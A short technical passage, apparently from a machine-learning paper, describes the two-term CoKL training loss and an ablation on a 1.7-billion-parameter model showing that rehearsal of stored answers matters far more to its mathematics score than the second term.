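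CoKL's loss has one term that raises the probability of stored correct answers and another that lowers the probability of the policy's own correct answers, so that only the proportions matter. In an ablation on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the mathematics score fell from 75 to 4 without rehearsal of the stored answers, but only to 73 without the second term.
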